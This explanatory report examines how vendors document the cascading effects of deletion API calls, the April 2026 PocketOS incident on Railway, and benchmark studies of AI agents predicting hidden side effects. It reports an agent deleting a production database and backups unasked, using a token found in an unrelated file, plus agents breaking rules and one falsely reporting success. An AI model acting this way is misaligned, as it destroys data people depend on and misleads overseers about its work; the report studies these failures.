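Chargebee, which manages subscriptions for other businesses, also has a call that deletes a customer, but its result differs from Stripe's. The page *Delete a customer* lists the types of record affected, including subscriptions, invoices, credit notes and payment sources. Chargebee permanently deletes the customer a few minutes after the request. An agent that assumed Chargebee keeps a deleted customer's history available, as Stripe does, could destroy invoices that the business needs for its taxes.

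On its endpoint page, Chargebee also suggests that a business that only wants to stop renewals can cancel or pause the subscriptions and keep the data. This helps because a request to "remove" a customer often means only that the business should stop charging them. None of the other endpoint pages compared here includes a suggestion for a less destructive call.

### Gaps that remain after reading both pages

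An agent can fill some gaps in a vendor's page on deletion by finding another page that describes the missing effect, but other gaps remain even if it reads all the vendor's pages.

Some vendors' pages name the types of things a deletion removes but not how many. GitHub warns that deleting a private repository deletes "all forks", and Stripe warns that deleting a customer cancels "any active subscriptions". Either phrase could cover none or hundreds. Documentation can't supply the number because it depends on the data in each account, so the agent has to get it from an inventory.

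Google Cloud's project guide is vague about which resources are deleted early. Google Cloud writes that "some services", such as Cloud Storage and Pub/Sub, delete resources much sooner than 30 days, but it doesn't give a full list. An agent about to shut down a project with a large database therefore can't tell whether the database has the full 30 days. Further down the same page, Google Cloud writes only that these services "may" delete data sooner.

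The guide is also inconsistent about billing. It first says that shutting down a project "stops all billing", but later says that charges may continue until the end of the billing cycle.

Google's guide to deleting users is similarly loose about recovery. It says that restoring a user also restores "some data", including mail, the main calendar and any Drive files that nobody has transferred. The guide lists the user's YouTube videos among the things deleted but not among the things restored. They might still come back, since "including" means the list may be incomplete, but an agent shouldn't promise their owner that they will. When the wording is this loose, it is safer to assume that a loss that "may" happen will happen, and that only the items named can be recovered.

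**Some pages give a recovery window only for the container, and its contents may be kept for more or less time.** Microsoft's endpoint page gives 30 days for a deleted user. An agent might assume that this covers everything the user had, but OneDrive files last much longer by default. On Google Cloud, some files may be gone after a week, before the project's recovery window ends.

Recovery within the window can also depend on what colleagues do in the meantime. Microsoft's training material for administrators says that a user's licence becomes available as soon as the user is deleted, and that an administrator can give it to somebody else. Microsoft's endpoint page gives the impression that a restored user gets their licence back. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong employee's account on Monday, and on Tuesday a manager gives the last free licence to a new hire. On Wednesday the company can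 restore the account, but it has no licence for the employee. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Managing Assigned Licenses for Deleted User Accounts* (2023) advises people who restore users with a script to check first that a licence is free.

Vendors' pages don't always mention effects outside the deleted container. Chargebee warns in a help article that deleting a customer can change the figures in a business's reports on payments, new revenue, sign-ups and cancellations. For example, deleting someone who joined in January could lower the January sign-up count in a report that managers have already shown to investors. An agent wouldn't find this effect by listing the customer's records, because the reports don't belong to the customer. Google Cloud's project guide doesn't mention the effects that deleting a project can have on other projects.

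A super administrator who deletes a user on Google's website can transfer the user's files during the deletion. The API request has no such option, since its body must be empty, so an agent using the API has to arrange the transfer beforehand. An agent that had read only the guide might send the request expecting Google to offer the transfer, and would then find the user already deleted.

Google also doesn't say on the endpoint page that legal holds block the deletion, so an agent that got an error might not realize that lawyers had asked the company to keep the data.

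Office 365 for IT Pros found that Microsoft's admin centre, the website administrators use, doesn't always handle a restored user's licence the same way as the API underneath it. A company that tested its recovery plan on the website should therefore test it again with the script or agent that would carry it out.

The layout of a page can hide information from some agents. Google puts its lists of what is and isn't deleted in sections that readers have to click to expand. An agent that downloads the page's text will probably get the lists, but one that works from screenshots in a browser could miss them.

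### Out-of-date pages and copies

Vendors update their own pages, but old copies remain online, and an agent that searches the web may find a copy first. Hackage's *Network.Google.Resource.CloudResourceManager.Projects.Delete* documents a library from 2015–2016 for calling Google Cloud from the programming language Haskell. According to that page, the delete call affects a project only if the project has no billing account. Google Cloud's current endpoint page doesn't list that condition, and its guide explains that Google disconnects the billing account as part of the shutdown.

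An agent that relied on the old text would believe that Google ignores requests to delete any project with a billing account. Most projects in serious use have one, so the agent might try the call on a production project, expecting nothing to happen.

Some copies are merely vaguer than the original. The *Delete User By ID* page from BlinkOps, which sells software that automates security work, still uses Microsoft's earlier wording about "user resources" and doesn't mention the mailbox or licences. It links to Microsoft's page, where an agent can find the better description.

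A vendor's newest page isn't always its most complete. GitHub's older deletion guide mentioned the wiki, issues and comments, which its current guide leaves out. An agent that relied on the latest version, as is usually sensible, would miss them. But the older guide isn't enough to tell whether they can be restored, because GitHub's recovery rules have changed since.

A vendor's current page can contain old text, such as the calendar notes in Google's guide to deleting users. An agent can catch such errors by comparing the dates on a page with today's date.

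### Research on API documentation

The studies below found that API documentation in general often lacks information, which makes the gaps above less surprising. None of them measured how often vendors document the effects of a deletion.

*How API Documentation Fails* (Uddin and Robillard, 2015) studied ten common documentation problems through two surveys of 323 professional software developers in total, and analysed 179 units of API documentation. The most severe problems were ambiguity, incompleteness and incorrect content. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026), which tests methods for repairing tool documentation, reports that Uddin and Robillard's respondents worked at IBM. It also reports that ambiguity and incompleteness came up 36 times among 79 example comments, compared with 25 for all presentation problems combined.

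The survey is more than ten years old, covers only one company's developers, and measured only the problems they noticed. Developers notice a missing explanation when it stops them from getting a call to work, but they can delete a repository without noticing that the documentation doesn't mention forks. The survey could easily underestimate such omissions.

*An Empirical Study on API Parameter Rules* (Zhong, Meng and colleagues, 2020) compared documentation directly with code. Zhong and colleagues built a tool that extracted parameter rules, which limit the values a caller can supply, from the code and documentation of software libraries. Huang quotes an example in which the text separating two values must be exactly one character long. According to Huang, the study covered nine libraries and 14,392 source files.

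Of the 5,334 parameters that had a rule, 86.2% had it only in the code, 10.3% only in the documentation and 3.5% (187 parameters) in both. Among those 187, the code and the documentation didn't match for 79 pairs of rules. So a programmer who read only the documentation would have missed most of the rules, and some of the rules they found would have been wrong.

The 86.2% figure is for parameter rules, so it doesn't show what share of deletion effects is undocumented. Parameter rules concern what goes into a call, while the set of things a deletion removes is a result of the call. There are also far more parameter rules than deletion effects, and many are too minor to document, whereas a vendor has more reason to warn customers that they will lose their mail.

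An undocumented deletion effect is worse than an undocumented parameter rule in two ways, though. A programmer can often find the rule in the library's code, but the customer of a hosted service can't see the service's code. Breaking a parameter rule also often causes an error, whereas a deletion with an unexpected effect can return the same success message as any other.

*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) covers documentation written for AI agents and presents Trace-Free+, a method in which an AI model improves tool descriptions. According to Huang, the paper found that fewer than 12% of real tool documents state parameter constraints or which tasks the tool is and isn't for. One tool in the paper had four parameters, all with blank descriptions.

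Trace-Free+ filled in the valid values for those parameters without any record of the tool being used. A model can often guess them correctly because many APIs follow the same conventions. Guessing the effects of a deletion this way would be riskier, because vendors differ so much. A model that had seen many APIs might reasonably write that deleting a customer leaves their invoices in place, which would be wrong for Chargebee.

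Agents that use MCP may see even less than an endpoint page shows. According to *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses a tool from its name, a description and a specification of its inputs, and can't see the code behind it. The paper examined 10,831 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents, and found that 3,449 gave wrong meanings for parameters and 3,093 didn't describe what the tool returns. Its standard for a complete description includes side effects, so an unmentioned cascade would count as a fault, but its main figures don't show how common such omissions are.

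Another study, *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 575 "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task. It confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies, most of them within a skill's documentation or between its documentation and its code. By default, it set aside cases where the code does more than the documentation describes, because these are "typically benign".

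That is reasonable for an extra feature, such as a chart tool that can also draw maps, but not for deletion. If a script for removing a repository also removes its forks and the instructions don't mention this, the code does more than the documentation describes, so an audit that followed the same rule would ignore the omission that matters most.

### Why vendors leave effects out

Vendors have good reason not to list every effect of a deletion on the endpoint's page. All customers see the same page, but the effects depend on what each customer has stored and set up. Salesforce, for example, can't list the types of record that its customers have defined themselves.

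A complete list would also go out of date quickly. Somebody would have to revise Google Cloud's page on deleting projects whenever any product changed its recovery period. An outdated list can do more harm than no list, because readers trust it.

These reasons don't explain a page as short as "Deletes a user." At almost every company that uses Google Workspace, deleting a user also deletes their mail and files, and an administrator has 20 days to restore them. Google could say this in one sentence with a link to the guide, and would need to update that sentence only when it updated the guide.

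The sentence should name the most serious loss rather than only link to it, because an agent that already knows how to write the request may not follow the link. Stripe does this for subscriptions, and GitHub's page for removing a collaborator warns about the person's fork. GitHub could add a similar warning to its page for deleting a repository, because that call can delete the forks of everyone on the team.

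## What did the deletion of PocketOS's database on Railway show?

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, kept its database on Railway, a cloud hosting company. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, an AI agent deleted the database with one API call on Friday 24 April 2026, and the backups disappeared with it.

Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the incident to Friday 25 April, but the 25th was a Saturday, the day PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account of it on X. Most press reports repeat Crane's account, so they add little evidence. Railway's account is a better check, and it confirms the central facts.

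The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning some password or key was not the one the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage where a service on Railway keeps its files.

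To do so, the agent needed a token, a long password that a program sends with its requests. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, explains that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. Without the address and the token, the request was:

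`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

In GraphQL, the language of Railway's API, a "mutation" is a request that changes something. The request identifies the volume only by a code and doesn't show that the volume held live customer data or had backups.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars from rental firms that no longer had records of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but Stripe, which the agent never touched, still had them as customers and kept billing them.

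### Why the backups went with the volume

A volume is a container, and its backups are contained resources. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers can schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups, which Railway keeps for 6, 27 or 89 days respectively. A customer can restore a backup only into the same project and environment.

These backups are "copy-on-write", so Railway doesn't copy the whole volume each time. If a database takes up 20 gigabytes and 1 gigabyte has changed since the last backup, that backup keeps the old version of the changed gigabyte and shares the other 19 with the volume. This makes backups fast and saves storage, but the shared 19 gigabytes exist only once.

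*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an engineering post by Abdelwahab from before the incident, describes the last step of deleting a volume. Railway's software runs a "recursive destroy" in ZFS, the system that manages its disks. A plain destroy command fails if the volume still has snapshots (saved earlier states), while the recursive option deletes the snapshots too. Railway's choice is the same as choosing CASCADE over RESTRICT when designing a database.

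Backups like these work well for restoring a table that someone overwrote by mistake, but they protect much less well against losing the volume itself.

Railway's restore procedure can create the same danger less obviously. When a customer restores a backup, Railway attaches a new volume to the service and keeps the old one, detached. According to *Backups*, any backups newer than the restored one stay on the old volume. That volume would look abandoned to an agent clearing out unused storage, although it might hold the most recent backups. But Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that restoring a backup removes the newer ones, so an agent would have to list the old volume's backups to find out whether any newer ones remain.

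### What the agent could have read beforehand

Ten days before the incident, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* described the delete call in one sentence: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." That is a clear warning about the database, but it doesn't mention backups, although the calls for creating and restoring them come next on the same page. A reader could easily assume that backups survive, since they have their own delete call.

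Railway's warning about backups was on its backups page, under "Caveats", after a note that the listed backup sizes may be slightly out of date. It read, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." An agent about to delete a volume has no obvious reason to open that page, and the warning refers to "wiping" a volume rather than deleting it.

Railway has separate API calls for wiping a volume, which empties it but leaves it in place, and deleting it, which removes it altogether. A careful reader would probably infer that deletion, the more drastic operation, also removes the backups. But in *purge all data in railway postgres*, a forum thread from about two years earlier, a user who wanted to empty a test database ran `volumeDelete` by mistake. The user couldn't find the wipe call in the API's published list.

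It was harder to find out whether anyone could undo the deletion. Railway had advertised a 48-hour window for restoring deleted volumes. Its dashboard provided that window, but its API deleted volumes at once. Abdelwahab's engineering post described the 48 hours as something customers get "on Railway", without an exception for the API. The post's sample code deletes immediately when a request doesn't ask for a delay. A programmer who studied the code might have suspected that API calls didn't ask for one, but the post doesn't explain which requests do.

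A Railway employee explained the difference most plainly in a support forum thread, antjanlaban (2026), *Postgress volume lost*. On 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, another customer had two volumes attached at the same place and deleted the wrong one with the same API call. The employee replied that the call deletes immediately and that the 48 hours apply only to deletions made in the dashboard. The employee also quoted the word "permanently" from the API page as the notice customers had been given.

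Railway had published the information across separate pages. An agent that read only the API page would have learned that the database would be permanently deleted, but it would have needed a second page and a small inference to learn about the backups. An agent that read only about the 48 hours would have been wrong about the API call it was going to make. When a general promise of recovery conflicts with the page for a particular call, it is safer to rely on the page for the call.

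Railway's API page also distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which it defines as the volume in a specific environment. The delete call takes the volume's ID and has no field for staging or production. In Abdelwahab's sample code, the deletion loops over every matching instance. One call might therefore delete the data in several environments, although neither Crane nor Railway has said whether this is how a staging task deleted production data.

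### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. Its answer became the most quoted part of the story. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID, and hadn't read Railway's documentation.

All of this may be true, but the agent's answer is weak evidence for it. A language model asked to explain a disaster will write an explanation that fits the conversation so far, which by then included the outcome and an angry question. It can do this without any record of why it acted as it did. The log of what the agent opened and ran before the call would be much better evidence, but Crane's post contains only the command and the agent's answer.

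The confession is also too harsh in one place. The agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, which change a project's code history. The rule's wording doesn't cover deleting a volume, though its purpose clearly does, and a person would probably have seen that.

If the agent's account is accurate, though, the sentence about backups might not have stopped it, because an agent that believes it is deleting a test volume has little reason to avoid losing the test backups too. It was mistaken about which volume it was deleting, as HTTPie's founder was about which repository he was changing, and general documentation can't correct that kind of mistake. Looking up the volume would have been more useful, and the API page gives a read-only request for the details of a volume in a particular environment.

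It is therefore unclear whether better documentation would have saved PocketOS's data. The case also doesn't show how often agents delete things without first reading about the call. On 10 April, thwu1 (2026) reported a similar loss in *My claude code deleted the whole project, is it possible to recover*, saying that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted an entire Railway project with its databases. The owner found no restoration email and no deleted project to restore. With PocketOS's and antjanlaban's, that makes three such losses on Railway within about two weeks, though antjanlaban's post doesn't mention an agent. These reports can't show how common the mistake is, because nobody writes to a support forum about a deletion that went as planned.

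### How the data came back

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days.

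Railway published its explanation in a post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab, who had also written the engineering post, wrote that the API call had set off a "cascading delete" that made the backups "look unavailable" on the website. This suggests that the backups still existed and that Railway had deleted only its records of them. Even so, PocketOS couldn't restore the backups for two days because it couldn't see them.

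Abdelwahab added that Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. The post doesn't explain whether PocketOS's restored data came from those, from its own backups or from the deleted volume.

Other customers have been less successful in getting their data back. In Book Smart's *Request for Backup Retrieval of an Accidental Deletion*, a customer who had wiped a volume offered to pay for a recovery, but a Railway employee refused and ruled out any appeal. In May 2026, after the PocketOS incident, an employee told the owner of a deleted project in *Need to restore a deleted project with production data* that Railway keeps no snapshots after the 48 hours. The user antjanlaban had asked specifically for any copy Railway might have, and was told only that the deletion was permanent.

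PocketOS got its data back after a post that much of the industry had read. Railway may have been able to recover antjanlaban's data too, or something about PocketOS's case may have made recovery easier. Either way, an agent should rely only on the recovery that a vendor promises to everyone.

### Who was responsible

Crane blames Railway more than Cursor. The API deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation, the token had far more permissions than its purpose required, and Railway stored the backups with the data they were meant to protect. Crane also points out that Railway was encouraging customers to connect agents to its platform and had promoted its MCP server the day before.

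Crane also puts some of the blame on Cursor. PocketOS had paid for a leading model and had written safety rules into the project's settings. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to a model, and that the API itself has to enforce the limits. Crane suggests requiring the volume's name to be typed before a deletion, but this would do little to stop an agent, which can type the name itself. Crane also suggests approval by text message or email, which would be harder for an agent to complete alone.

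Railway's defence is that its API worked as APIs should. Companies run automated scripts that create and delete volumes all day, and those scripts depend on the API carrying out any request with a valid token. Abdelwahab conceded that the lack of an undo was a fault, and that the page for creating tokens didn't make the levels of access obvious.

The post is less convincing where it describes the call as a "legacy endpoint" that let the agent skip Railway's protections. Ten days earlier, Railway's documentation gave the same call as the ordinary way to delete a volume through the public API, with no hint that it was outdated.

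Crane also writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one for a single workspace (a team's shared area) and one for a single project. A customer can restrict the project token further to one environment. Crane was therefore wrong about projects and environments. A token restricted to staging would probably have prevented this deletion.

But Crane's complaint holds in a narrower form. PocketOS wanted a token for managing domains, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe any token that a customer can restrict to one kind of task, although apps that sign in on a user's behalf can have narrower permissions. If PocketOS had made a project token for its production domains and left it in the same file, the agent might still have been able to delete the production volume.

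Others blame PocketOS. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, one person replied that customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key "in a random file". Crane answers that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, faults the company for using the agent against live infrastructure. The agent's task was in staging, but the agent could read a file that gave it access to production, so the two environments were not effectively separated. PocketOS also had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. With one, it would have lost a few hours to recovery instead of a weekend.

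These explanations are compatible. A narrower token, a 48-hour delay, a separate backup or an agent that asked first would each have prevented the loss or greatly reduced it. As of late April, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### What Railway changed

Within a week, Railway gave volumes deleted through the API the same 48-hour recovery window as volumes deleted in the dashboard (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*, 2026). It also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups, so a volume restored in time should still have them.

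| Action | Until late April 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a volume in the dashboard | 48 hours to undo | 48 hours to undo |
| Delete a volume through the API | Immediate | 48 hours to undo |
| Wipe a volume | Data and backups deleted; staff have refused to restore them | Data and backups deleted; no way to recover them |

The change doesn't cover wiping a volume. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after accidentally replacing a volume, and was told that a deleted volume can be restored within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it. Wiping is now more dangerous than deleting, although it sounds milder because the volume is still there afterwards. An agent that had read about Railway's new protection and, out of caution, wiped a volume instead of deleting it would not have that protection.

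Railway's later guide to backing up Postgres databases is clearer than the pages available to PocketOS. It states that backups don't protect against deleting the volume, and tells customers to keep a copy elsewhere. In December 2026, the older backups page still warned only about wiping a volume.

The API's reply doesn't reflect the new rule either. In August, a customer deleted a volume and got `{"volumeDelete": true}`, but the volume stayed in the list. The customer concluded the call had failed, tried several other ways of deleting the volume, and reported a bug. *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, by meirelon, records that the first deletion had worked and the volume was still in its 48-hour waiting period.

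The volume was left behind when the customer deleted the database service it belonged to. Railway's dashboard shows each volume on its service's card, so this one didn't appear there, and the only visible way to cancel its deletion was a link in an email. An agent that made the same call by mistake would have two days to cancel the deletion, but it wouldn't learn from the reply that it had made a mistake or that it had two days to fix it, and the email would go to somebody else.

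## How well do AI agents predict effects that a tool does not report?

If neither the tool's reply nor the vendor's pages list what a deletion removes, an agent has to work it out. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on this kind of reasoning in ServiceNow, and the models did badly.

The test ran on a practice copy of ServiceNow filled with invented data. The copy has more than 4,000 business rules, which typically set one value in response to another, and 55 workflows, which carry out longer chains of steps. Agents act on the system through 108 tools and can't see the rules or workflows.

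Two of the workflows show how an action that looks harmless can have an unwanted effect. Each employee has a clearance level, and some equipment requires a minimum level. One workflow lowers an employee's clearance by one if they have more than three pieces of equipment. Another takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the employee has. Suppose Tom has clearance level 3 and three pieces of equipment, including a laptop that requires level 3. If an agent assigns him a spare monitor, the first workflow lowers his clearance to 2, and the second takes away his laptop. The tool reports only that the assignment succeeded.

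### One update and 88 logged changes

In one of the paper's examples, an agent updates a single incident, which is a record of a fault or a request for help. The database log then lists 88 changes in four tables, with 78 entries created, 10 modified and none deleted. One table holds the incident, and the others hold measurements and the deadlines the support team has promised to meet.

The 88 changes may involve only a handful of records, because each entry in the log is one field of one record. A new record with 13 fields would add 13 entries. However, Gupta and colleagues left many of ServiceNow's internal tables out of the log, and some actions cause hundreds of further changes in those tables.

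### Finishing a task without breaking a rule

In 50 of the benchmark's 234 tasks, an agent has to carry out a job of about 13 steps without breaking a stated rule, such as a limit of three active incidents per person. Each model saw only the tools' replies in one condition, and in the other also saw a log of the database changes after each action, including those made by hidden workflows.

| Model | Replies only: finished | Replies only: finished, no rule broken | With the log: finished | With the log: finished, no rule broken |
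|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

When Gemini 3 Pro could see only the tools' replies, it completed 19 of the 50 tasks but broke a rule in 16 of those 19. Checking only for task completion would have missed these violations.

The log helped every model, Sonnet 4.5 most of all, but it would come too late for a deletion. An agent that sees Tom's clearance drop can still change its next step, but it can't restore a mailbox that the log lists as permanently deleted. Many companies also wouldn't give an agent such a log, because detailed logging is expensive and reading it often requires extra permissions. The "replies only" columns are therefore closer to an agent's situation on a hosted service.

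When the agents broke a rule, they generally didn't try to undo the violation. Some tasks were impossible to complete within the rules, and none of the models recognized this, although their instructions told them to report such cases. This is worrying for deletions, because the right response to a deletion request is sometimes to stop and ask.

In another 50 tasks, the models reviewed a finished sequence of actions and had to name the broken rule and the action responsible. They got 4% to 6% right from the replies alone and 24% to 42% with the log. When a sequence broke only one rule, scores rose from 10–20% without the log to 70–80% with it. The models evidently understood the rules fairly well when they had the evidence, but they couldn't supply it themselves when it was missing.

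### Predicting the changes beforehand

Gupta and colleagues also tested prediction directly. They gave each model the database layout, tool descriptions, worked examples and a sequence of one to five actions, then asked it to list every change the actions would cause.

The score was the number of correct predictions divided by the number of changes that the model predicted or that really happened. For example, if we count whole records for simplicity, deleting Harbour Hotel's Salesforce account affects 79 of them. A model that predicted only the loss of the account and its 13 direct children would get 14 records right and miss 65, so it would score 14/79, or 18%. Predicting changes that didn't happen would lower the score further.

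GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. For a single action, the best score was 32%, and no model produced a complete and correct list. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 predicted far too few changes. Gemini 3 Pro predicted about the right number but often the wrong ones.

In a reverse test, the models saw the changes and had to name the action that caused them. They chose the right tool about 80% of the time but got every detail right in only 18% to 28% of cases. A common mistake was to give a person's username where ServiceNow needs an internal ID.

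These scores probably understate how well the models would predict the effects of a deletion. A prediction counted only if it gave the right table, field, old value and new value, so a model that correctly predicted that a deadline would move but gave the wrong date got no credit. Someone deciding whether to delete an account needs to know that the files will disappear, not the contents of every field. The models also scored above 50% on actions that manage users, and much lower on those that manage help articles and the catalogue of things employees can order.

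In another way, the scoring is too generous for deletions, because it treats a missed change and a wrongly predicted one as equally bad. A team may lose its calendar if an agent wrongly predicts that the calendar will survive, whereas the opposite mistake only leads somebody to spend a few minutes making an unnecessary copy.

### Newer models

Newer models have since superseded all those in these tests. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran four newer models on 20 of the 50 longer tasks. Without special software, GPT-5.6-Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash each completed 35% of the tasks without breaking a rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 25% and Kimi-K3 20%.

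That is a clear improvement on 2% to 8%, although the two papers used different instructions and, with only 20 tasks, each task changes the score by five percentage points. The newer models still broke a rule in 25% to 45% of the tasks. Stronger models are already available, so these scores may be out of date too. They are also only indirect evidence about prediction, because an agent can finish a task safely by luck or by checking each step.

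### Learning hidden rules by experiment

Gao and colleagues then tried to teach agents the hidden rules with E-Ledger, a harness, meaning software that surrounds a model and controls how it uses tools. E-Ledger records what the agent has learned about the current task and keeps a list of known hidden rules. It also checks every proposed action against company policy, using a program the agent can't bypass.

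The check depends on accurate information. If E-Ledger's record still shows Tom's clearance as 3 after a hidden workflow has lowered it to 2, the program will approve equipment that he is no longer allowed to have. The list of hidden rules starts empty, and a second system, WorldAbduct, fills it in.

WorldAbduct searches the records of past runs for signs of a change that no tool reported, such as a field that was false early in a task and true later. It writes a guess about the cause. A separate agent tests the guess in a fresh copy of the environment, using new records and at most 50 actions. The agent can confirm the guess, revise it up to three times or leave it unresolved. Only confirmed rules go on the list.

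In one training task, an agent had to register six pieces of equipment, including a server worth $10,500. ServiceNow stored the server's cost as $12,575, which was the only mistake the grading program reported. The other five items cost less than $10,000, so WorldAbduct guessed that ServiceNow increases costs that exceed $10,000.

The guess was reasonable but wrong. The marking program had stopped at the first mistake and never checked the other items. When the testing agent registered new equipment at $9,000 and $10,000, ServiceNow stored $10,850 and $12,000. After several more tests, the agent had the real rule, which applied to every price and model it tried:

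stored cost = 1.15 × submitted cost + $500

It also found that ServiceNow does not overwrite the cost if someone corrects it afterwards. An agent that knows this can register the equipment, read back the cost and correct it.

The table below gives the share of the 20 tasks that each model finished without breaking a rule. MemoHarness, the strongest rival method, draws general lessons from past runs.

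| Model | Plain agent | E-Ledger, no learning | E-Ledger with MemoHarness | E-Ledger with WorldAbduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20% | 25% | 65% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 65% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 50% | 75% | 80% |

WorldAbduct beat MemoHarness by 5 to 15 points, but that is only one to three tasks per model, so the lead could partly be chance. The evidence that the hidden rules matter is stronger. When Gao and colleagues removed the list of rules from the finished system running on GLM-5.3-Flash, its score fell from 75% to 40%.

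The rules were also accurate. Of the 54 that WorldAbduct confirmed across the four models, a comparison with the real workflows found 49 fully correct, five partly correct and none entirely wrong. One partly correct rule described the cascade that follows when someone deactivates a user, but missed an exception involving the reassignment of a manager. An agent with that rule would know that deactivating a user affects other records, but could still be wrong about a particular record.

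Testing the guesses made the system safer. Without the tests, GLM-5.3-Flash finished just as many tasks but broke a rule in 15% of them instead of 5%.

### Why the experiments need a place where mistakes are free

To find the cost rule, the testing agent registered eleven fictitious pieces of equipment and created an imaginary employee. In a real company, these entries would have stayed in the equipment records until somebody removed them. An experiment about deletion would do more harm, because an agent can only test whether deleting a user also deletes their calendar by deleting a user who has one.

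The researchers could reset their system after every task. A grading program reported mistakes during training, and the agents could look up stored values that the tools' replies left out. An agent in real use has no grading program, and on many hosted services it can't look up everything a deletion affects.

Some effects also happen too late for a quick test to reveal them. ServiceNow changed the equipment's cost about a second after the agent registered it, so the agent could soon see the result. Google, however, permanently deletes a user's files 20 days after the user is deleted. An agent that deleted a test user and checked a minute later would learn what becomes inaccessible immediately, but not what can still be recovered a month later.

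The 20 test tasks were new versions of the ten types of job that WorldAbduct had trained on, with the same hidden rules. The results therefore show that agents can learn the rules of a system they have practised on, but not that they can predict effects on a system they have never used, which is the usual situation when somebody asks an agent to delete something for the first time. On a live service, the nearest equivalent to such practice is rehearsing the deletion in a disposable container.

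### How much documentation helps

If the vendor has published the rules, reading them would take less effort than discovering them. Two benchmarks compared agents with and without documentation, and the results were mixed.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 tasks in replicas of Slack (messages), Box (files), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. The models wrote code that called the services' APIs. Giving them the relevant service's API documentation raised the share of tasks completed correctly by an average of 7 percentage points. A second score, which gives more weight to tasks with many requirements, rose by only 2.4 points, which could be chance. The documentation seems to have helped more with simple tasks than with complicated ones.

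Some models did worse with documentation. On Google Calendar tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 11.9 points on the second score, while Qwen3-VL gained 12.3. When the researchers supplied the documentation for all four services at once, scores on Linear fell by 4 points on average, and GPT-OSS-120B lost 14.9. The irrelevant pages probably interfered with the models' predictions. An agent often needs several of a vendor's pages to predict what a deletion will do, but loading everything the vendor has published could make it less reliable.

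Documentation helped most when it gave the models new information. Box released an API for "hubs", which are shared collections of files, in July 2025, after the training data of most of the models ended. Documentation raised scores by 19 points on tasks with hubs, but by only 3.4 on other Box tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no documentation when it was first asked to organize files in a hub. It tried a different Box feature called collections, got empty replies and then reported success. It completed the task when it was given the documentation.

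An agent is therefore likely to benefit most from reading about deletion rules that have changed recently, such as Microsoft's 2026 limit on legal holds or GitHub's newer rule about forks of personal repositories. But it may not know that a rule has changed, and so have no reason to check.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) found no overall benefit. The agents it tested worked from a command line on ServiceNow, GitLab (a site for code, like GitHub) and ERPNext (software for company accounts and stock). The table gives the share of 729 tasks that the agents completed.

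| Platform | Sonnet 4.6, no documentation | Sonnet 4.6, with documentation | Opus 4.6, no documentation | Opus 4.6, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 73.6% | 67.3% | 79.1% | 81.2% |
| GitLab | 76.5% | 79.1% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| ERPNext | 67.6% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| All three | 72.7% | 71.8% | 78.7% | 79.2% |

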